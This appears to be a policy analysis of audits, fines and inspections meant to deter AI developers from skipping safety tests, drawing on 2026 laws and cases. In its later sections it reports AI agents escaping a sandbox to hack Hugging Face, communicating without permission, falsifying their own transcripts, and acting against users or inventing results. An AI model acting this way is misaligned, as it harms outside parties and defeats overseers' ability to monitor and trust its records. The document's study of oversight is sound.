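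California has also begun to regulate auditors. SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits AB 1405 covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

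Neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit. BSA, a software trade association that opposed SB 813, welcomed late amendments clarifying that developers can build and sell AI in California without hiring a verifier. The same amendments removed a proposed state commission and the plan for minimum safety standards. California will therefore vet auditors without requiring audits. Illinois will require audits, but developers will judge whether an auditor is competent. In the deterrence condition, SB 813 can raise the detection rate d, but it leaves the inspection probability q to developers, and those with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

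### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has also been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the start of these fines.

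The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The same limit applies to a provider that refuses access to its model or gives the Commission misleading information, so obstructing the Commission does not lower the maximum fine. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer that fails to have the audit done faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, about the price that Brundage and colleagues give for a second-level audit. A developer that had gained $100 million by skipping a test would much rather pay this fine than let an auditor find out, and raising only the fine for the skipped test would not change that.

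The Act also has a trigger for investigation. A panel of 60 independent experts, in place since June 2026, can issue an alert when a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Next Web reports that an alert activates the Commission's powers of investigation, and that a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

The Act does not require the Commission to evaluate a given share of models, so the Commission's position resembles the inspection game, in which larger fines do not change the breach rate. The Commission could avoid this result by announcing each year how many models it will evaluate and choosing them at random.

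### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

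In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | An internal safety team, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | A board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

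The auditors will thus start work a month before the companies must settle the standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could hold their first reviews without any audit results. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord specifies an inspector but leaves all other choices about enforcement open. The promise to hire an auditor is easy to check because a company must name one by the deadline. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor examined anything important.

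Some auditors have objected to this, including Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might judge controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work.

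*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms sell this kind of work, and rules on qualifications would keep out some of their competitors. Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides the services it discusses, and A-LIGN's staff profile *Patrick Sullivan* appears on a site that advertises security audits and certification against AI standards. Their argument is still sound, because the Gujarat trial found the same problem they describe. If a developer can replace an auditor that finds 80% of breaches with a cheaper one that finds 20%, the penalty needed in the running example rises from $125 million to $500 million, even with an audit of every release.

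Auditors' qualifications won't fully solve the problem if nobody yet knows how to audit AI systems well. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A detection rate measured one year could therefore overstate the actual rate the next year.

### What the fines can deter

The deterrence condition gives the largest gain that each maximum fine can deter. The table assumes courts always impose the maximum, so it overstates how much the law deters.

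| Maximum fine | Certain detection | Every release inspected (p = 0.8) | A quarter of releases inspected (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million: California, or a first violation in Illinois or New York | $1 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| $3 million: a later violation in Illinois or New York | $3 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| $7 million: a later violation in all three states | $7 million | $5.6 million | $1.4 million |
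| 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $240 million | $60 million |
| 3% of an $81 billion turnover | $2.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $486 million |

Even if detection were certain, a $3 million fine would not deter the $100 million breach in the running example, so no number of inspections can make up the difference. The developer gains $1.67 million for each day it cuts from its test, so this fine would deter it from ending the test one day early but not two. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes.

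A lot depends on how courts count violations. If each missing day of testing were a separate violation, the maximum in Illinois for skipping all 60 days would be

$1 million + 59 × $3 million = $178 million.

With p at 0.8, the expected fine would be $142 million, enough to deter the breach. In California the same count would give a maximum of $60 million and an expected fine of $48 million, which would not be enough. No court has ruled on whether each day counts as a separate violation. The violations that Levi and colleagues list for Illinois include failing to publish a document, have the audit done or report an incident, which suggests one violation per duty rather than per day. A legislature that didn't want to raise the caps could strengthen deterrence a great deal by defining each missing day as a violation.

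The EU's fine depends on the size of the company. The next table shows how likely an inspection must be to deter a breach if the Commission always imposes the maximum fine and an inspection detects a breach with probability 0.8.

| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum fine | Inspection probability for a $100 million gain | Inspection probability for a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | About $17 million (the €15 million minimum cap) | Not possible | Not possible |
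| $4.2 billion | $125 million | 1 | Not possible |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 0.42 | Not possible |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| $81 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.05 | 0.51 |

For the largest developers, the EU could deter the breach in the running example by evaluating about one release in 20. But such a company would probably gain far more from a 60-day head start than the $100 million assumed in that example. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days of revenue, or about nine days after allowing for breaches that inspections miss. So even if the Commission inspects every release, the fine deters a company with steady revenue only when the head start is worth less than about 15% of its revenue over those 60 days.

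Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue is now three and a half times last year's, roughly the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the 15% falls to about 4%. The Commission must also keep its fines proportionate, so it may stay well below the maximum. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, deterring a company with a turnover of $81 billion from a $100 million breach would require inspecting half its releases.

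### Losses beyond the fine

A developer could lose much more than the fine. Customers might leave, investors might sue, a court might order a model off the market, or a government might cancel a contract. F should include all these losses. The shutdown after the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant cost its owner far more than the fine did.

Suppose the fine is $3 million and every release gets an audit that finds 80% of breaches. Let L be the other losses and r the chance that a finding leads to them. The breach does not pay when

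0.8 × (3 + r × L) ≥ 100, in millions of dollars,

so r × L must be at least $122 million. For a company the size of Anthropic, that is only about 0.15% of a year's revenue, or 13 hours of sales. Even if only one finding in ten did any damage, a loss of 1.5% of annual revenue would be enough. The reply is therefore quite plausible for a very large developer and a gain of $100 million.

It is less convincing when the gain from a breach is larger or the company is smaller. If the gain is $1 billion and one finding in ten does damage, the loss has to reach about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue to deter the breach. A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to lose almost a quarter of it to be deterred from a breach that gains it $100 million, even if every finding did damage.

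To punish a breach, customers must also hear about it, understand that a missing test matters even when nothing has gone wrong, and have a better supplier to move to. They may not hear about it, because the developer publishes the audit report itself and may redact it. Customers who leave only after an accident would rarely punish a skipped test, because skipped tests rarely cause accidents. In Burnat and Davidson's model, evidence of harm is of little use to customers who would find it expensive to switch. If the audits found similar faults at every leading developer, nobody would gain by moving.

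Lawsuits have the same weakness, since a plaintiff normally has to show a loss and a skipped test may harm no one. According to LegiScan, the Illinois act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Shareholders of a listed developer could sue if it falsely told them it had run a test. Such a claim would probably require a fall in the share price, and insurance might cover part of the developer's costs.

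An order to withdraw a model is more dependable. In the running example, where each day on the market is worth $1.67 million, a 73-day withdrawal would supply the missing $122 million. The penalty would also scale with the developer's daily gain from the model. The European Commission can already order a withdrawal, but the effect depends on whether the authorities would do so when millions of people, and perhaps the government itself, rely on the model.

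Contracts can work similarly if they specify the penalty in advance. A government could require suppliers to pass a yearly audit and reserve the right to cancel the contract if they fail. Each developer would need to have at least $122 million in profit at stake, and the government would have to be willing to go without the product. Reputation alone is too uncertain to rely on. An enforceable withdrawal order or a cancellation clause could close the gap, but none of the three state laws makes either one automatic after a failed audit.

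### Proposals for stronger rules

Brundage and colleagues recommend their first assurance level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A first-level audit can't detect intentional concealment, so it can't deter breaches that developers deliberately hide, however large the fine. The Illinois law does not specify which level its audits must reach. Requiring at least the second would deter breaches more than a modest increase in the fine would.

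They also want auditors to examine slow-changing matters such as company governance at regular intervals, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for everything that changes quickly. Each finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held. Under Illinois's yearly schedule, an auditor might not examine a model released two months after an audit until ten months after its release, when a newer model may already have replaced it. A review at each release would find the breach in time for the authorities to order the missing test.

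To deal with weak auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal addresses most of Desai's complaints, though the recent cuts at the accounting board show that a government can weaken such a body.

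Another recommendation is legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for people who test AI systems in good faith. It would cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and it should not leave injured people with nobody to sue. It could produce more tips and lower the cost of inspections, because outside researchers would have less reason to fear legal action from developers. It would not reduce the penalty for a developer's breach. A safe harbour for developers that pass an audit would be riskier, because the more liability a clean report removed, the more a developer would pay for a lenient auditor.

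OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how far a regulator's powers should go. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares their proposals from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's proposal includes an evaluator that can't stop a release. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

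In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would slow down Anthropic, which Amodei runs, but they would also burden smaller rivals that have fewer people to spare for compliance.

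Resident evaluators could probably tell when the 60-day waiting period began. Outsiders may have no way to know, because a company can start using a model internally without announcing it. But current state fines would still be too small. Even with a permanent team of evaluators, the penalty in the running example would have to be about 40 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

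The power to block a model therefore matters more than the evaluators' presence, and its effect depends on what happens if the government does nothing. If a company may proceed unless officials object, an agency that is short of staff or reluctant to annoy a national champion can let the model through by staying silent. Requiring the company to wait until an inspector has confirmed the test would avoid this problem.

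## Inspections and alleged breaches at AI developers so far

AI safety laws are too new to have produced records like those of nuclear plants or audit firms. The only cases so far are a handful from 2026. They provide rough values for the cost of an inspection and some idea of what triggers one, but much less information about how many breaches an inspector would find.

### The investigation at OpenAI

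In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The visit was originally planned for two days, starting on July 29, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. METR published the findings on August 26.

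OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part and how and why they acted, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the planned fixes would help. The investigators therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had kept a commitment, as an inspection must.

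The access also fell short of what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, which The Decoder lists in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
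| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the scope excluded training |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

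METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI's staff for their openness. But it acknowledges in a footnote that its investigators worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry, because it would not need developers to invite it back after a harsh report.

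Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. The outside investigators could not address those subjects either, because the agreed questions did not cover them. The objection that OpenAI's terms limited the investigation is therefore fair, even though the investigators learned a great deal within those terms.

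### What the visit suggests about cost

If all three investigators worked full-time for the four weeks between the first visit and publication, at an assumed $2,000 a day each, their time cost about $120,000. They also used $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which brings the total to roughly $0.5 million, a quarter of the inspection cost in the running example. This total doesn't include the time OpenAI employees spent answering questions and assembling data, or the risk to OpenAI's secrets.

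A full investigation would cost more because METR expects it to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. At the same daily rate of computing use, 30 days of analysis would use $2 million in credits and 90 days would use $6 million. The assumed $2 million is therefore reasonable for an inspection of moderate depth, but probably too low for a full inquiry into a serious incident.

Besides money, the investigators needed fast access to OpenAI's models. The company raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them process the transcripts more quickly. A less cooperative developer could offer generous credits and still slow an inspection by keeping the limit low, so an inspection agreement should set a minimum speed as well as a budget.

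### What it suggests about detection

We cannot estimate a detection rate from the visit, because OpenAI had already announced the incident, so the investigators knew there was something to find. The visit does show how much detection depends on the records a developer hands over.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' messages to each other and looked for the transcript each one came from. They could trace only three of the 15 messages in the sample that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages,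 the investigators found the exact source of 93 and linked nearly all the others to an agent.

If the evidence of a breach sits in a single record, and an inspector who has that record recognises the breach 80% of the time, then access to 30% of the records gives a detection rate of 0.24. If the inspector examines a quarter of releases, the penalty in the running example must be about $1.7 billion. With 90% of the records, the detection rate is 0.72 and a penalty of about $556 million is enough. The extra records deter breaches as much as tripling the number of inspections would.

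OpenAI supplied them voluntarily. A developer with a breach to hide could have stopped at 30%, and without the random check the investigators would only have suspected that something was missing. Any inspector can use the same check where two records of the same events exist. For example, an inspector could trace a random sample of computing jobs on a cloud company's bill to the developer's own logs.

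On the third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A search found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but the search missed some known cases, and METR cannot rule out subtler ones.

If the first 285 transcripts were typical, about 20 of them contained falsified passages while the investigators were working on them. More records alone might not have exposed the problem sooner, since the investigators also had to know what to look for. Because of such falsifications, an honest developer can unknowingly hand over false logs. Inspectors should prefer logs that the AI system under inspection cannot access.

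The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a useful safeguard, though it would mean sharing one developer's secrets with a rival's system.

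### What set off the investigation

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The Decoder reports that by the time OpenAI made the connection, at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

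California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED explains that the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A trigger that depends on severe harm can therefore miss an event that both companies treated as serious.

The outside investigators arrived 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which was soon enough to support a penalty but too late to stop the attack. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm. Incidents that harm a technically skilled company are probably among the easiest to discover, so the speed of discovery here is weak evidence of how quickly a skipped safety test would be discovered.

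### A promise with two readings

Outsiders can sometimes allege a breach without any inside access. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

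OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project compared the framework with what OpenAI had published about the release and concluded that the safeguards were missing. Under SB 53, a developer that does not follow its published framework breaks the law.

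OpenAI denies any breach. It says the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show this in testing. It concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous and says it clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

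Even an inspector with full access might not be able to settle the matter. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project replies that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks on its own, so the company cannot prove that the new one lacks long-range autonomy. The outcome depends on who has to prove what, and the framework's wording does not make that clear.

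In the running example, if ambiguity lets a developer escape half of the findings against it, the penalty must double from $500 million to $1 billion. Removing the ambiguity would be much easier. A law could require developers to clarify disputed wording before a release rather than alongside it, or require courts to read unclear promises against the company that wrote them. The second rule would also give developers a reason to write clearly, though some might respond by promising less.

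The Midas Project's check cost almost nothing compared with a $2 million inspection. But checking public documents can reveal only contradictions that a developer has published. A company that falsely claimed to have the safeguards would have passed. A developer can also easily avoid this kind of trigger by publishing less or making its framework vaguer.

In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The state sued OpenAI in November over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the claims are based on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the suit may never establish what the framework required. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

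### A check across four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the closest thing to a periodic inspection of the leading developers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or inventing results.

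This check could start without a complaint or accident, so it could cover problems that had not yet harmed an outsider. Because it covered four companies at once, it could also show which of these problems several companies shared. It singled out no company, which may make such a check easier to accept than an investigation after an accident.

However, an incident is a breach only if the developer had promised to prevent it, so the 44 incidents cannot be turned into a breach rate. Participation was also voluntary, as with California's audits, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed away.

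The survey's findings also became outdated quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the report was published. According to an OpenAI presentation cited in METR's later account, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. If the next survey came a year after the first, it would cover such a development about ten months after the attack.

### The official response

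In early August 2026, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) identifies them as Republicans. They believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect from retaliation employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it can show that such testing is safe.

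Preserving records and protecting employees would make a breach easier to find. Halting testing removes the gain from continuing without safeguards and gives the developer a reason to produce evidence quickly. But the letter was not a court order, so its force depended on what the states would do if OpenAI refused.

More inquiries followed. Alabama's attorney general announced one in late August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The same article mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November (Baker,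 *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The chance that somebody investigates after a public accident is therefore close to one, but we can't estimate from these cases what it is when nothing visible has gone wrong.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the claim, but it suggests that an authority with legal powers can learn things that outside groups invited in by a developer do not, since METR's agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

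In its suit, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. A court would have to find 20,000 violations by each entity for the fines to match the $100 million gain in the running example, which is conceivable only if it counts something like each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices. That could matter far more than the fines, but the profit from an internal experiment is hard to determine.

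In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Bonta used problems that OpenAI had itself disclosed as evidence against it. Other developers may conclude that disclosing less is safer. Lowering penalties for developers that report their own failures would reduce this danger, and so would requiring all developers to report them.

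### Tips from employees

Investigators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Several OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nearly all the transcripts came from a single week in July, so the interviews covered events missing from the transcripts.

An employee takes a greater risk by sending a tip than by answering questions in an interview the company has arranged. None of these cases is known to have begun with an employee's tip, so they give no evidence of how often insiders would come forward.

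Nervous employees can weaken deterrence by sending fewer tips and by answering inspectors' questions less freely. Suppose an inspector relies on tips alone, the share of breaches leading to a tip falls from 40% to 30%, and the chance that an inspection finds the breach falls from 80% to 60%. The overall chance of detection then falls from 32% to 18%. With a $500 million penalty, the expected loss from a breach falls from $160 million to $90 million, so these two modest changes are enough to make a breach that gains the developer $100 million profitable.

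In August, the attorneys general demanded that employees be protected from retaliation. That protection may not be enough for employees who are unsure what they may discuss with an outside evaluator. A more useful rule would name the outside bodies that employees may contact and list the kinds of material they may share. An inspection agreement could provide such a list before the first interview.

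### The breaches that are missing

All these cases became public because something was visible from outside or a company cooperated. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, the Midas Project could compare published documents, and METR's survey had four willing participants. If three managers at another developer had secretly altered a test result, none of these routes would have revealed it.

Companies that disclose their failures also look worse than those that don't. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers may have had such failures too. If inspectors chose their targets by counting known incidents, they would visit the most open companies most often and give the rest a reason to stay quiet.

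OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 and had outside investigators in its offices eight days later. This one case disproves the claim that such access must take months to arrange. But a few cases cannot establish how often inspectors detect breaches. If an inspector has looked for one breach and found it, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Four successes out of four would still be consistent with a rate of 40%. An inspector would need 17 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that its rate is at least the 80% in the running example. Real cases are also a biased sample, because breaches that inspectors miss usually go unrecorded.

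Planted breaches would avoid this bias, since whoever plants them knows how many there are. The investigators at OpenAI did something similar when they started from 100 known messages and counted how many they could trace. A government could hide 17 alterations in copies of a developer's test logs and have an inspector look for all of them in one visit. The result would apply only to the kinds of breach that the government planted.
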